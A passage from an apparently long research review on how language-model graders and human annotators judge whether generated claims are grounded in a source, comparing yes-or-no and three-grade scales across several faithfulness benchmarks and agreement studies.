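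VeriGray could have tested whether finer grading helps, but the researchers merged the seven labels into two before calculating ranking loss, so GPT-5 got no credit for correctly placing a quotation above an inference. Scoring its original answers would show whether the finer distinctions improved the ranking or added noise.

### Accepting only the top grade

The most encouraging result for finer grading comes from a test of selective prediction, in which a grader decides the cases it is confident about and leaves the rest to a person. The test measures coverage, the share of sentences the grader accepts, and selective risk, the share of accepted sentences that are unfaithful.

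The researchers used the labels as levels of confidence. A lenient rule accepts every sentence labelled Out-Dependent or higher. A stricter one accepts both kinds of supported sentence, and the strictest accepts only Explicitly-Supported ones. Risk fell consistently as the rule became stricter. With GPT-5 and the web pages, the strictest rule brought the risk below 4% while covering more than 60% of sentences.

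Suppose the grader accepts 600 of 1,000 sentences with a risk of exactly 4%, so it lets through 24 unfaithful ones. If about 150 of the 1,000 are unfaithful, as in VeriGray, the other 400 contain the remaining 126 or so. A person who checks only those 400 reads 40% of the sentences and could catch about 84% of the unfaithful ones.

Risk fell at the last step, as sentences that graders called explicitly supported were unfaithful less often than those they called implicitly supported. Separate grades help an editor only if error rates differ in this way.

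But a yes-or-no grader can also be selective if it gives a score between 0 and 1, because the user can accept only the sentences with the highest scores. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* doesn't compare the two methods. A comparison should fix coverage at, say, 60% for both and count the unfaithful sentences each one accepts.

### The closest thing to a direct comparison

In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) asked a model grader both a two-way and a three-way question about the same summaries. They used all 750 summaries in FaithBench, ten for each of 75 articles. The grader saw nine of an article's summaries with human annotations, then judged the tenth.

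The three-way question used FaithBench's Benign as its middle label, for additions that world knowledge supports. The table shows how many summaries with each human label received each verdict.

| Human label | Two-way: consistent | Two-way: inconsistent | Three-way: consistent | Three-way: benign | Three-way: unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent (203) | 176 | 27 | 179 | 4 | 20 |
| Benign (84) | 50 | 34 | 51 | 10 | 23 |
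| Questionable (67) | 29 | 38 | 28 | 13 | 26 |
| Unwanted (396) | 74 | 322 | 84 | 18 | 294 |

The grader rarely used the middle label, Benign, and often applied it wrongly. It correctly labelled only 10 of the 84 Benign summaries, and 18 of the 45 summaries it labelled Benign were Unwanted.

Tamber and colleagues exclude the Benign and Questionable summaries when they calculate accuracy. Doing the same for the two-way question gives a balanced accuracy of 84.0%, which matches the figure they report for their best grader, OpenAI's o3-mini. The counts can also be used to collapse the three-way verdicts in different ways and to include the Benign summaries.

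| How to score the verdicts | Two-way question | Three-way question, collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out Benign summaries; a "benign" verdict is a pass | 84.0% | 82.2% |
| Leave out Benign summaries; a "benign" verdict is a fail | 84.0% | 83.5% |
| Benign summaries should pass; a "benign" verdict is a pass | 80.0% | 79.6% |
| Benign summaries should fail; a "benign" verdict is a fail | 80.4% | 80.0% |

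The yes-or-no check scores higher in every row, but never by more than 1.8 points. With a few hundred summaries of each kind, gaps this small could well be due to chance. It is more reasonable to conclude that the third label didn't help than that it did harm.

The result doesn't settle whether the three grades beat a yes-or-no check. An addition can be benign because it is true, even if the article gives no reason to believe it, whereas an inferable claim has to rest on the source. The grader also judged whole summaries, which can mix one invented detail with several sound inferences. And the annotated examples used all of FaithBench's labels in both runs, so they marked harmless additions even when the grader could answer only "consistent" or "inconsistent". If a third label helps by drawing attention to such additions, the two-way run may already have had most of that benefit.

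No published experiment on ordinary text seems to do the cleaner version, in which one grader judges the same individual claims with a yes-or-no question and with the three grades, and both sets of instructions explain inference equally well. (Work on descriptions of a model's internal states raises separate problems.)

### Agreement after merging labels

Studies more often ask one detailed question and merge the labels afterwards. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), five people sorted 100 examples of model behaviour into eight categories. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.869 with all eight categories and 0.952 after the researchers merged them into faithful and unfaithful. A model grader matched the majority of the five on 99 examples with eight labels and on all 100 with two. This suggests that grading with many labels can still be reliable if the categories are distinct.

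*GRACE* (2026) found a similar gap for steps in a model's reasoning. Pairs of people reached a kappa of 0.82 on whether a step was faithful to its source and 0.75 on the category of error. When three models judged steps for the benchmark's training data, all three agreed on faithfulness for 79.2% of the steps and on the category of error for 62.1%. Judging whether a step is wrong is apparently easier than judging what is wrong with it, but that doesn't mean people or models would judge faithfulness better if they weren't also asked for the category.

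The choice of labels to merge can also change how biased a grader looks. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with human assessors on answers from a competition for systems that search for sources and cite them. Both judged whether a cited passage gave a sentence full, partial or no support.

On 6,742 pairs of a sentence and a passage, people and GPT-4o chose the same label 56% of the time. Given how often each used the three labels, they would agree on about 34% by chance, so kappa is about 0.33. If only full support counts as a pass, people passed 41% of the pairs and GPT-4o passed 46%. If partial support also counts, people passed 65% and GPT-4o passed 82%. The same verdicts therefore make GPT-4o look slightly or much more lenient than people, depending on whether partial support counts. Partial support isn't the same as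 being inferable, so these figures don't show how GPT-4o treats inferable claims.

### Changing the definition instead of the number of labels

A clearer definition can improve a yes-or-no check far more than any published result suggests a third grade would. The evidence comes from Valjakka and colleagues, who tested two rules for the same label, "hallucination", on 900 answers by three small models. If *R* is the short reference answer and *c* is a claim in the model's answer, the rules are:

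- Faithfulness to the reference: fail the answer if *R* ⊭ *c* for any claim.
- Factual correctness: fail the answer if *R* ⊨ ¬*c* for any claim, or if any specific claim is false.

Under the first rule, correct answers that add true details fail. Switching to the second rule helped GPT-5.4 most on the 300 answers by Mistral-7B, where its kappa with the human labels for factual correctness rose from 0.02 to 0.62. The number of answers it wrongly flagged fell from 144 to 40, but the number of bad answers it missed rose from zero to 17.

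Two further experiments suggest that the rule itself made the difference. When the researchers removed the extra details from answers and applied the first rule again, the share of correct answers the grader flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. They also varied the rule and the structure of the instructions separately, with GPT-5-mini as the grader. Changing the rule improved agreement whether the instructions were brief or structured, while adding structure without changing the rule had no detectable effect.

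The clearer rule didn't help every grader. Llama-3-8B, a small model, became too lenient. On Mistral-7B's answers, its false alarms fell from 65 to 2, but its misses rose from 43 to 117.

GPT-5.4 improved with the same two labels throughout. Three grades wouldn't have solved its problem, because a true detail that can't be inferred from the reference would still be graded ungrounded. However many grades it uses, a team that wants to measure factual correctness needs to ask something other than whether the reference supports the claim.

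Instructions matter just as much when there are three labels. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, had model graders label each answer as supported, partially supported or unsupported by a reference. "Partially supported" meant that the answer left out some of what the reference contained. Zhang made these answers by keeping half of the reference's points, then changed only the graders' instructions. The table shows how many of the 200 partially supported answers in one dataset each grader labelled correctly.

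| Instructions | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the answer into claims and check each against the reference | 55.5% | 16% | 12.5% |
| Judge the answer as a whole, including its completeness | 70% | 46.5% | 45.5% |
| Split the reference into claims and check that the answer covers each | 95% | 87% | 74.5% |

Checking each claim in a correct but incomplete answer reveals no errors, so the low scores in the first row are unsurprising. The best method also depends on how completeness is defined. Judging the answer as a whole did better in the earlier results, but splitting it into claims did better on 60 examples that Zhang labelled by hand using a looser definition.

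Sharma and colleagues also found that agreement with people fell sharply on both scales when a language model rewrote their grading criteria at greater length. For reports by Gemini, macro F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.56 with two grades and from 0.57 to 0.42 with three. Adding short examples to the criteria raised agreement by about two to four points.

### The number of rating levels

The best evidence that a middle option can help a model comes from web search. In *Beyond Yes and No*, Zhuang, Qin and colleagues (2023) had one model judge the relevance of the same documents with different sets of options, then ranked the documents by its answers. The score in the table, averaged over eight datasets, measures how well the top ten results put the most relevant documents first. A perfect ranking scores 1.

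| Options | Score |
|---|---|
| Yes, no | 0.477 |
| Relevant, not relevant | 0.479 |
| Highly, somewhat, not relevant | 0.499 |
| Perfectly, highly, somewhat, not relevant | 0.497 |
| A number from 0 to 2 | 0.477 |
| A number from 0 to 4 | 0.502 |

Grading with three worded labels produced better document rankings than grading with "relevant" and "not relevant" on all eight datasets, including one whose human labels had only two levels. Adding a fourth label did not improve the rankings further. Three numbers without words did no better than yes or no, so the wording of the middle option seems to matter as well as its presence. Scales that went up to 9 or 10 did worse than those that stopped between 4 and 8.

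These scores use the probabilities that the model assigned to the options, not just the option it chose. With three labels worth 0, 1 and 2 points, a document's score is

0 × P(not relevant) + 1 × P(somewhat relevant) + 2 × P(highly relevant)

When Zhuang and colleagues ranked documents by relevance using three labels, the score was 0.499 with the grader's probabilities but 0.399 with the chosen label alone, because many documents tied. A yes-or-no question with probabilities scored 0.477. For ranking claims, keeping the probabilities may therefore matter more than adding a grade. However, the study tested relevance rather than grounding, and Zhuang and colleagues warn that better rankings don't guarantee more accurate labels.

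Research on longer scales is harder to apply. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* compared the ranges 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 by measuring agreement between the average scores of twelve people and six models on 150 items. Agreement was 0.853, 0.805 and 0.840 respectively, where 1 is perfect. But raters could use fractions on every scale, such as 3.7 on the shortest, so the experiment tested the range of numbers rather than the number of grades. The best range also varied by task. It was 0–5 for summaries, 0–10 for chatbot answers and 0–100 for the similarity of two sentences.

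Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, found that longer scales made model graders more consistent with themselves. Each grader scored answers separately and also compared them in pairs. The scores and comparisons sometimes conflicted, for example when a grader chose the answer it had scored lower. These conflicts became rarer as the scale grew from 5 points to 10 and then 100.

Part of this improvement is almost automatic, because two answers with equal scores count as a conflict whenever the comparison picks a winner, and ties are less common on a longer scale. Averaging over the grader's probabilities also accounted for much of the gain. For the largest Llama model tested, averaging cut conflicts from 23.3% to 17.1% on the 5-point scale, and moving to 100 points then raised them slightly, to 17.9%. Wang and colleagues were grading overall answer quality, which has many more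 degrees than the three ways a source can relate to a claim.

Two other studies give mixed evidence. In *PersistBench* (2026), three model graders agreed with one another most often on a 5-point rubric, but they could all have made the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a grader called Jev was too generous on yes-or-no criteria and mostly too harsh on criteria with several levels. The two sets of criteria also differed in subject matter and in the source of the correct labels, so the extra levels may not have caused the difference in grading.

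## Where do graders confuse the middle grade with the other two?

In the study whose labels come closest to the three grades, the model grader and a human confused inferable claims with ungrounded ones about twice as often as with directly derivable ones. A grader who marks an ungrounded claim as inferable accepts an invented claim, and one who marks an inferable claim as directly derivable hides a step of reasoning from the reader.

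### Guessing about people from three facts

*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) introduced MirageBench, a benchmark for what language models assume about their users. The researchers assembled 150 personas, each with 15 attributes such as job, home and diet. They showed the models only three statements from each, to imitate chatbots that remember what a person has told them and use it in later answers. Alex, for example, works as a software engineer at a startup in Seattle, had an amazing time rock climbing last weekend, and has a cat that knocked over a cup of coffee.

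Twelve models then did six tasks for each persona, such as writing a dating profile or describing the person's home. Claude Opus 4.7 split the answers into 143,616 claims and graded each against the three statements. The examples below come from several personas.

| MirageBench label | Meaning | Example | Closest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Restates what the person said | Someone who had an amazing time climbing enjoys climbing | Directly derivable |
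| Reasonable | Goes one common-sense step further | Someone still watching anime at 4 a.m. might be a night owl | Inferable |
| Stereotype | Relies on what a group is supposedly like | A software engineer has a modern, functional apartment | Ungrounded |
| Fabricated | Has no basis in the statements | A climber with a cat wants a partner who loves adventure | Ungrounded |

Sun and colleagues call stereotyped and fabricated claims over-inference. The share of over-inferred claims ranged from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B. On average, 25.9% of claims were grounded, 32.5% reasonable, 10.5% stereotyped and 31.1% fabricated. Reasonable claims were the largest group, so a small shift in the boundary between reasonable and over-inferred claims would noticeably change the over-inference rate.

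The rate also depends on what counts as the source. One task was to recommend a weekend itinerary, but the grader had to label "The user is planning a weekend trip" as fabricated because only the three statements counted as evidence. If the user's request were part of the source, that claim would be inferable. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their rates are therefore an upper bound for tasks that take such facts for granted.

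### The check on 400 claims

One person labelled 400 of the claims, 100 from each of the grader's four categories, without seeing the grader's labels. The two agreed on 89.8%, with a kappa of 0.863. With the labels collapsed into acceptable and over-inferred, agreement rose to 95.0% and kappa to 0.900.

| Human label | Grader: grounded | Grader: reasonable | Grader: stereotype | Grader: fabricated |
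|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded (109) | 99 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Reasonable (83) | 1 | 79 | 3 | 0 |
| Stereotype (94) | 0 | 5 | 85 | 4 |
| Fabricated (114) | 0 | 9 | 9 | 96 |
| F1 for the grader's label | 0.947 | 0.863 | 0.876 | 0.897 |

The person agreed with 99 of the grader's 100 "grounded" labels. The "reasonable" label was the least reliable. Of those 100 claims, the person considered seven grounded, five stereotyped and nine fabricated.

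Merging the stereotype and fabricated labels gives something close to the three grades, with 93% agreement and a kappa of about 0.89. Of the 28 remaining disagreements, 25 involve the middle grade, with 17 between inferable and ungrounded and eight between directly derivable and inferable. The other three are between directly derivable and ungrounded.

The grader's leniency also affects the headline figure. It passed 14 claims as reasonable that the person considered over-inferred, and labelled six claims as stereotypes that the person considered grounded or reasonable. If those error rates hold for the whole benchmark, average over-inference by the person's standard would be about 45.5% instead of 41.6%. This estimate is rough because only one person labelled the claims, which also leaves unknown how often two people would agree.

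One persona shows how the line between grounded and reasonable can be confused. The persona said, "Spent the whole morning trying to get the perfect lighting for my TikTok," and the model wrote that the user believed good lighting could make or break a video for viewers. The human labeller called the claim grounded, while the grader called it reasonable. The grader's label seems better, because the user described only an action and the claim adds a belief that might explain it. The benchmark's own example of a grounded claim has a similar weakness, since one amazing weekend of climbing doesn't quite establish that Alex enjoys climbing in general.

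The most common kind of disagreement between the grader and the human, 13 out of 41, was over whether a claim was a stereotype or a fabrication. These disagreements don't affect the three grades, because both labels count as ungrounded. In one case, a model claimed that a user who knits, keeps a rare parrot and improvises on the piano drinks coffee in coffee houses. The grader labelled this a stereotype about that sort of person, while the human labelled it a fabrication because nothing in the statements concerned cafés.

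### What the stereotype label adds

A claim based on a stereotype is still an inference. The reader starts from something the person said, such as "I work as a software engineer", and adds a premise about software engineers. The claim that the flood ruined some of the library's books also adds a premise, about water and paper. The flood claim is a better inference because water nearly always ruins paper, whereas many software engineers live in cluttered old houses.

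The line between reasonable and stereotyped claims therefore depends partly on how reliable the premise is. Sun and colleagues instead draw it by whether the evidence is about the individual or a group. The two tests can conflict. "This nurse sometimes works nights" relies on the person's occupation, but it may be a safer guess than "This user is a night owl", which relies on one late evening. The inferable grade depends on whether the source and the premise together make the claim very likely.

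Separating stereotypes from fabrications still helps explain why a model over-infers. The table shows the average composition of the answers to each task.

| Task | Grounded | Reasonable | Stereotype | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a birthday gift | 40.0% | 32.9% | 8.8% | 18.3% |
| Write a dating profile | 34.0% | 37.5% | 4.5% | 24.0% |
| Plan a weekend | 26.0% | 35.3% | 10.2% | 28.5% |
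| Say what causes the user stress | 22.0% | 38.2% | 9.1% | 30.7% |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 12.0% | 39.8% | 7.8% | 40.4% |
| Describe the user's home | 15.0% | 27.2% | 19.8% | 38.0% |

Letters of recommendation and descriptions of homes both contain many ungrounded claims, but the mix of claims is different. The models invented achievements for the letters because that kind of letter calls for them. For the homes, they had little information except the person's job, and a fifth of the claims were stereotypes. A yes-or-no check would have recorded only that about half the claims in each kind of text failed.

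The label also helps explain a difference between personas. Fifty of them fit common stereotypes and 50 defied them, like the kindergarten teacher who knits and lifts heavy weights. Over-inference was 44.8% for the first group and 37.0% for the second, and it was higher for the first group in all 12 models. Stereotypes accounted for 5.1 points of the 7.8-point gap and fabrications for the other 2.7. Perhaps the unusual facts in the second group made stereotypes harder to apply.

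Sun and colleagues recommend that chatbots tag what they store about users as stated, inferred with a link to the evidence, or generated without evidence, which is nearly the same as the three grades. In a small pilot with two personas, GPT-5.5's memory grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes to 125 over eight rounds of conversation. It kept "urban professional lifestyle" even after the persona described visiting a big city for the first time. The instructions encouraged models to keep old entries but allowed them to remove contradicted ones.

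### Different models draw the line in different places

The 12 models also graded their own claims, using the same four labels. Qwen3-8B labeled 13.0% of its claims as over-inference, and Kimi-K2.5 labeled 58.2% of its claims that way. Claude Opus 4.7, which graded all the answers, gave that label to 48.7% of Qwen3-8B's claims and 43.1% of Kimi-K2.5's.

Across the 12 models, those that reported less over-inference tended to have more of it according to Claude. The rank correlation was −0.60, but with so few models the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.90 to 0.06, so there may be no such relationship. It is clearer that the models' own reports varied widely, spanning 45 percentage points compared with about 14 when a single model did the grading.

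Sun and colleagues suggest that lenient models call nearly all their own guesses reasonable, while strict ones readily call them stereotypes. The models may also have been biased towards their own work, and GPT-5.5 split each answer into about 34 claims, while Claude found 12. Even so, a one-line definition such as "a natural one-step inference" evidently leaves a lot to the grader's judgment.

Self-grading was more useful for comparing answers by the same model than for comparing models. When grading their own answers, nine of the 12 models rated an answer with above-average over-inference worse than one with below-average over-inference at least three-quarters of the time. A team could therefore use a model's own grades to decide which of its answers to check, but not to decide which model is more careful.

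### Inferred from the source or remembered?

A claim can look like an inference from the source when it came from the model's training data. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* examined this problem in answers written from briefs about neighbourhoods in Chicago, Paris and Hanoi. The Chicago brief listed four convenience stores but no supermarket.

Graders labelled every claim by where it came from and whether it was right. A claim based on the brief was either correct or a misreading. A claim from outside the brief was either "recall", if it was true or defensible, or a hallucination. Inferences had no separate label, so a correct inference from the brief got the same label as a correct quotation.

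One person and Claude Fable 5.1 labelled the same 2,203 claims. They agreed on 85.0% (kappa 0.685) and disagreed on 330. The largest group of disagreements was 88 generic or hedged claims, such as "convenience stores offer limited fresh produce", which the person attributed to the brief and the model attributed to memory.

The right label depends on how the grader reads the claim. If it is about convenience stores in general, it is ungrounded even if true, because it doesn't depend on the brief. If it is about the four stores in the brief, it is inferable, because a reader can reach it by applying common knowledge to those stores. Rewriting such claims to say which stores they are about would probably settle many of these cases before grading begins.

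Another 51 disagreements concerned conclusions drawn from false claims. If an answer wrongly says there are supermarkets nearby and concludes that the area is good for people who cook, the conclusion follows from the answer but not from the brief. The person marked such conclusions as misreadings, while the grader judged them on their own and often found them defensible. Under the three grades, such a conclusion is ungrounded, because a claim has to follow from the source, not from an earlier mistake in the answer.

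Another 44 disagreements arose when a model accepted a false statement that the researcher had planted in the question. The person and the grader both counted this as an error, but the person classed it as misreading the brief and the grader classed it as a hallucination.

### Why high correlations can hide these disagreements

When Claude and the person disagreed, Claude gave the harsher label 65% of the time, but their error rates put the 16 model configurations in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.96). A grader can be too strict with every model and still rank them correctly. The configurations were also easier to rank because they ranged from very small models that misread basic numbers to much larger ones.

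The correlation also covers only errors, meaning misreadings and hallucinations. Whether the 88 generic statements came from the brief or from memory doesn't affect it, since both graders considered them acceptable. Collapsing the labels into acceptable and wrong raises kappa from 0.685 to 0.74, but it also groups claims supported by the brief with true claims that the brief doesn't support, so the higher figure measures agreement about correctness rather than grounding.

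*Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* therefore advises more caution about the split between the brief and outside knowledge than about overall error rates. Agreement also fell as the questions demanded more judgment, with a kappa of 0.72 for factual questions, 0.68 for reasoning questions and 0.62 for questions containing a planted false statement.

Model graders don't seem to be consistently harsher or more lenient than people. In MirageBench, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the more favourable label in 24 of the 41 disagreements. A team that wants to correct for its grader's bias therefore has to measure that bias on its own material.

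### Hedged claims

Hedges such as "may" and "probably" also make the middle grade harder to apply. In MirageBench's example, someone only "might be" a night owl. Such hedges weaken almost any claim enough to make it easy to support. "The library's pipe burst because it was old" is ungrounded, but "The pipe may have burst because it was old" is hard to reject because the source doesn't rule it out.

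*MISHAP-BENCH* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about sound recordings, counts a guess about who made a recording or where it was made as grounded if the model labels it as a guess. This lenient rule makes sense for a test of whether models present inventions as facts. It would suit the three grades less well, because a text made up entirely of labelled guesses would pass.

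A safer approach is to remove the hedge, grade the remaining claim and record the hedge separately. The claim about the old pipe is then marked ungrounded but hedged, so an editor can see that the source doesn't support it and that the writer was careful. This doesn't work when the source itself is hedged. If an engineer reports that age may have caused the burst, the same claim is directly derivable with the "may" but not without it.

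### FaithBench's benign and questionable labels

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gave uncertain cases their own labels. Its 11 annotators marked unsupported passages in summaries by ten language models. They labelled a passage benign if a reader would accept the addition, questionable if people might disagree about it, and unwanted otherwise. Each summary received the worst label given to any of its passages.

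The models' ranking depended on which of these labels counted as failures. When only unwanted hallucinations counted, 49.2% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries failed and it ranked fourth of ten. When benign and questionable ones also counted, 83.6% failed and it tied for seventh. In a fifth of its summaries, the most serious hallucination was benign. The model apparently added more background than its competitors, and whether that is a fault depends on what the reader wants from a summary.

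Graders agreed less when uncertain cases were included. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.748 for consistent and unwanted summaries, 0.679 when benign summaries were grouped with the consistent ones, and 0.58 when questionable summaries formed a third group. Bao and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that borderline hallucinations are subjective and need their own labels. They also admit that agreement on the benign and questionable labels is low and that better categories are needed.

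*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* attributes the confusion to the subjective definitions of the two labels and gives examples from FaithBench that the paper's rules label differently. In one, Turkey says a Russian jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", and the summary says "Syrian airspace". All the FaithBench annotators labeled this unwanted, but under the paper's rules it is ambiguous, because "its" could refer to more than one country.

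Another summary wrongly credits Camilo Villegas with equalling a golf record. Of four FaithBench annotators, one called the sentence benign and two called it questionable. Under the newer rules it is a fabrication, which seems clearly right. Someone who knows little about golf could easily miss the mistake, so the "questionable" labels here reflected confusion about the text rather than a reasonable difference of opinion.

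The criticism of the definitions is persuasive, but a few chosen examples can't show how often the definitions misled annotators. The examples also don't show that people agree more under the newer rules, since the paper reports no agreement figure to compare with FaithBench's.

### Quotation, compression and inference

The distinction between stating and inferring matters most in research on provenance, which traces each sentence of a text to the source sentences it is based on. *TROVE* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) labels each link between a sentence and its source as quotation, compression (a paraphrase or summary), inference, or "other", which includes contradictions. Quotation and compression together correspond roughly to the directly derivable grade.

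Parts of a single sentence can be linked to the source in different ways. In "The Harlow Street library, which opened in March 1998, was 26 years old when the pipe burst," the opening date is quoted from the source, while the age is inferred from two source sentences. The three grades require splitting the sentence into claims, which separates the date from the age.

The inference label in *TROVE* is also broader than the inferable grade, because it includes expanding, generalising and making something more specific. A generalisation often follows from the source, as "The library had a flood in 2024" follows from a source that gives the month. A more specific version, such as "The library had a flood on 12 June 2024", adds a day that the source doesn't give. A grader who accepted every expansion as an inference would give the middle grade to claims with invented details.

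*GenProve* (2026) uses the same three names but counts close paraphrases as quotations, whereas *TROVE* reserves that label for full or partial copies. "The bill for the repairs came to £60,000" would therefore be a quotation in *GenProve* and a compression in *TROVE*. This difference doesn't affect the three grades. In *GenProve*, the model also has to label the links while it writes the answer. MirageBench suggests that using the same model as writer and grader is risky.

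Eight graduate students annotated the 5,199 sentences in *TROVE*, starting from links suggested by GPT-4o. Different annotators labelled a tenth of the examples to measure agreement. They agreed less on the type of link than on the source sentences.

| Source material | Kappa: which source sentences | Kappa: type of link |
|---|---|---|
| One document, Chinese | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| One document, English | 0.64 | 0.53 |
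| Several documents, Chinese | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Several documents, English | 0.60 | 0.49 |

People therefore found it harder to say how a sentence related to its source than to find the source. Some of those disagreements must be between quotation and compression, which the three grades don't distinguish, so agreement on whether a sentence is an inference could be higher. But every annotator saw GPT-4o's suggestions, which may have increased their agreement.

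Language models also had difficulty telling the types of link apart. Zhu and colleagues tested 11 models and found that larger ones did better, but none did well. The models' overall scores were much higher when a search first selected likely source sentences. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rose from 9.6 to 51.2 out of 100. That score averages success at finding sentences and at labelling all types of link, so it doesn't measure inference separately. The improvement suggests a practical cause of wrong grades, since a model that never finds the second of two source sentences can't determine that a claim follows from both.

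### Is disagreement a mistake?

Graders sometimes disagree because one of them overlooked something. In *VERISCORE* (2024), a study of fact-checking, annotators did not fully agree on nine items. The paper lists four reasons, including misread names, long and complicated claims, and evidence that supports a claim only indirectly, where an annotator could miss the connection. An annotator who misses it would grade an inferable claim as ungrounded, and pointing out the connection should settle the disagreement.

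FaithBench offers a rough way to separate oversights from real differences. Its annotators worked alone at first, and agreement in some batches was as low as 0. They then discussed their disagreements, with encouragement to keep their label if they were confident in it, and agreement rose considerably. Bao and colleagues conclude that even experienced people miss hallucinations. The low agreement on benign and questionable cases remained after this discussion, so oversights probably don't explain most of it. (Discussion can also make people agree for bad reasons, such as deferring to a confident colleague.)

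Pavlick and Kwiatkowski made the best-known case that some disagreement is real. They took pairs of texts from five existing datasets and had people rate on a sliding scale how strongly one text supports the other. According to *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020), those datasets had reported high agreement overall, but people disagreed about particular pairs because they interpreted the situations differently. If one reader imagines the library's staff carrying the books upstairs and another imagines an empty building at night, they will reasonably disagree about whether the flood ruined any books.

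Other persistent disagreements come from annotators' mistakes. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* studied sentences that leave out an activity, such as "She began the book", which could mean reading it or writing it. Annotators disagreed mainly because some of them failed to imagine a different scenario. Usually only one label was correct, so storing everyone's answers as equally valid would have preserved the mistakes.

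Annotators in *AmbiFC* judged whether sections of Wikipedia supported a claim, refuted it or did neither ("neutral"). They disagreed most often between "supported" and "neutral", on 20,366 sections, compared with 10,778 for "refuted" and "neutral" and 6,248 for "supported" and "refuted". The line between supported and neutral is also the line between inferable and ungrounded claims. The counts are raw, so part of the difference may only reflect how common each label was.

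People who give a whole summary a single label may also pass it if most of it is right. To test for this averaging bias, Zhang and colleagues had five language models judge every sentence in four sets of summaries, then compared the human labels with the average and the worst of the sentence judgments. The human labels were closer to the average than to the worst for all five models in two sets, and for three of the five in the other two.

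They also looked for summaries that people had passed but in which all five models rejected at least one sentence. These made up 2% to 40% of the passed summaries, depending on the set. An annotator reviewed a sample of 78 rejected sentences and found that 61 were unfaithful. For the other 17, the models had been too strict or the annotator couldn't decide.

When a model grader disagrees with a human label for a whole text, the human label is often wrong. That is a good reason to compare graders on individual claims. Even sentences may be too large, because Zhang and colleagues found that people also sometimes passed a sentence that contained an unsupported part.

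### How far clearer instructions help

If disagreements come from vague rules, better rules and examples should reduce them. Soi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, although their grader had only two labels, grounded and hallucinated. Seven researchers labelled 1,000 answers about sound recordings. The team then improved the model grader's instructions step by step and measured its agreement with the researchers' labels.

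The grader was helped most by a rubric for each question that described what a grounded and a hallucinated answer would look like. Six examples labelled by people helped further, as did a later revision of the general instructions. Letting the grader search the web made little difference. With all of these changes, the grader agreed with people on 90.1% of answers (kappa 0.797).

The wording of the rubric alone noticeably affected agreement, with three versions giving kappas of 0.722, 0.781 and 0.797. For example, a question might ask which violin technique is used in a recording of solo piano. A rubric that requires the model to point out the question's mistake would fail the answer "I cannot identify a violin technique from this clip", even though that answer invents nothing. The answer would pass if the rubric also accepted admissions of uncertainty.

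These gains may be somewhat overstated. The team revised the rubrics and instructions by studying disagreements with the human labels, took the six examples from the same labelled set, and then measured agreement on that set, so some of the improvement could come from fitting those particular answers. The annotators could also see a rubric while labelling, which would have helped them and the grader apply the same standard. A new set of answers would be a fairer test.

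People still agreed with each other more than the grader agreed with them, by 0.08 in kappa and 4.2 percentage points. People disagreed with each other on about 6% of the answers.

The most useful rules probably concern the line between inferable and ungrounded. They should cover whether the user's request counts as part of the source and how to grade generic statements, hedges and conclusions drawn from false claims. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* has such a rule for quoted statements. A summary may present a statement as fact if the document attributes it to a clearly identified source, but it must convey uncertainty if the source is anonymous. The rule makes annotators decide the same way in cases where either decision would be reasonable.

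A rule can't settle whether two days of flooding make it very likely that the staff lost some of the books. For such claims, it makes sense to record how much graders disagree, as Kalouli and colleagues propose. An editor can then treat a claim differently depending on whether all five graders called it inferable or only three did.

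## In which kinds of writing does the middle grade change the result most?

The treatment of inferences affects a score most when nearly every claim is an inference, as in reports on why customers chose a product. A strict yes-or-no check would fail almost all of those claims, and a lenient one would pass most of them. But a third grade reveals little about such a report, because nearly every acceptable claim gets it. The grade separates claims better in texts that mix statements with inferences, such as summaries of conversations. (For comparison, about 22% of the sentences in VeriGray's summaries are inferable, as are about a third of MirageBench's claims about users.)

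### Summaries of conversations

People who know each other leave a lot unsaid. In one dialogue, Greg tells Betsy he has to work late, she asks about Johnny, and they argue over who can pick him up from kindergarten. GPT-4's summary called Johnny "their son", though neither says whose child he is. In *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024) named this a circumstantial inference, a claim that the conversation suggests but gives no direct evidence for.

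Two linguists marked unsupported passages in summaries by GPT-4 and a smaller model, Alpaca-13B, and a researcher then sorted the errors by type. About 38% of these errors were circumstantial inferences, compared with 1% of the errors made by BART, an older model trained specifically to summarise. About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained at least one error. If inferences like the one about Johnny are acceptable, that figure overstates GPT-4's error rate.

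Not all circumstantial inferences deserve the middle grade. Parents who argue about a kindergarten run are very likely talking about their own child, so the claim about Johnny is inferable, or nearly so. In another dialogue, Peyton asks Cameron to bring a video game, and Cameron replies, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." The summary calls Peyton their daughter. The researchers find this plausible, but people also call their partners "honey", and Peyton could be a son, so the claim looks ungrounded.

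Automatic checks had more trouble with the newer models' summaries. Four older methods had a balanced accuracy below 50% on them, no better than guessing. ChatGPT did better, especially when it looked for each type of error separately:

| What ChatGPT had to do | Balanced accuracy on older models' summaries | Balanced accuracy on GPT-4's and Alpaca's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether the whole summary is consistent | 73.0% | 60.3% |
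| List the unsupported passages | 73.5% | 63.9% |
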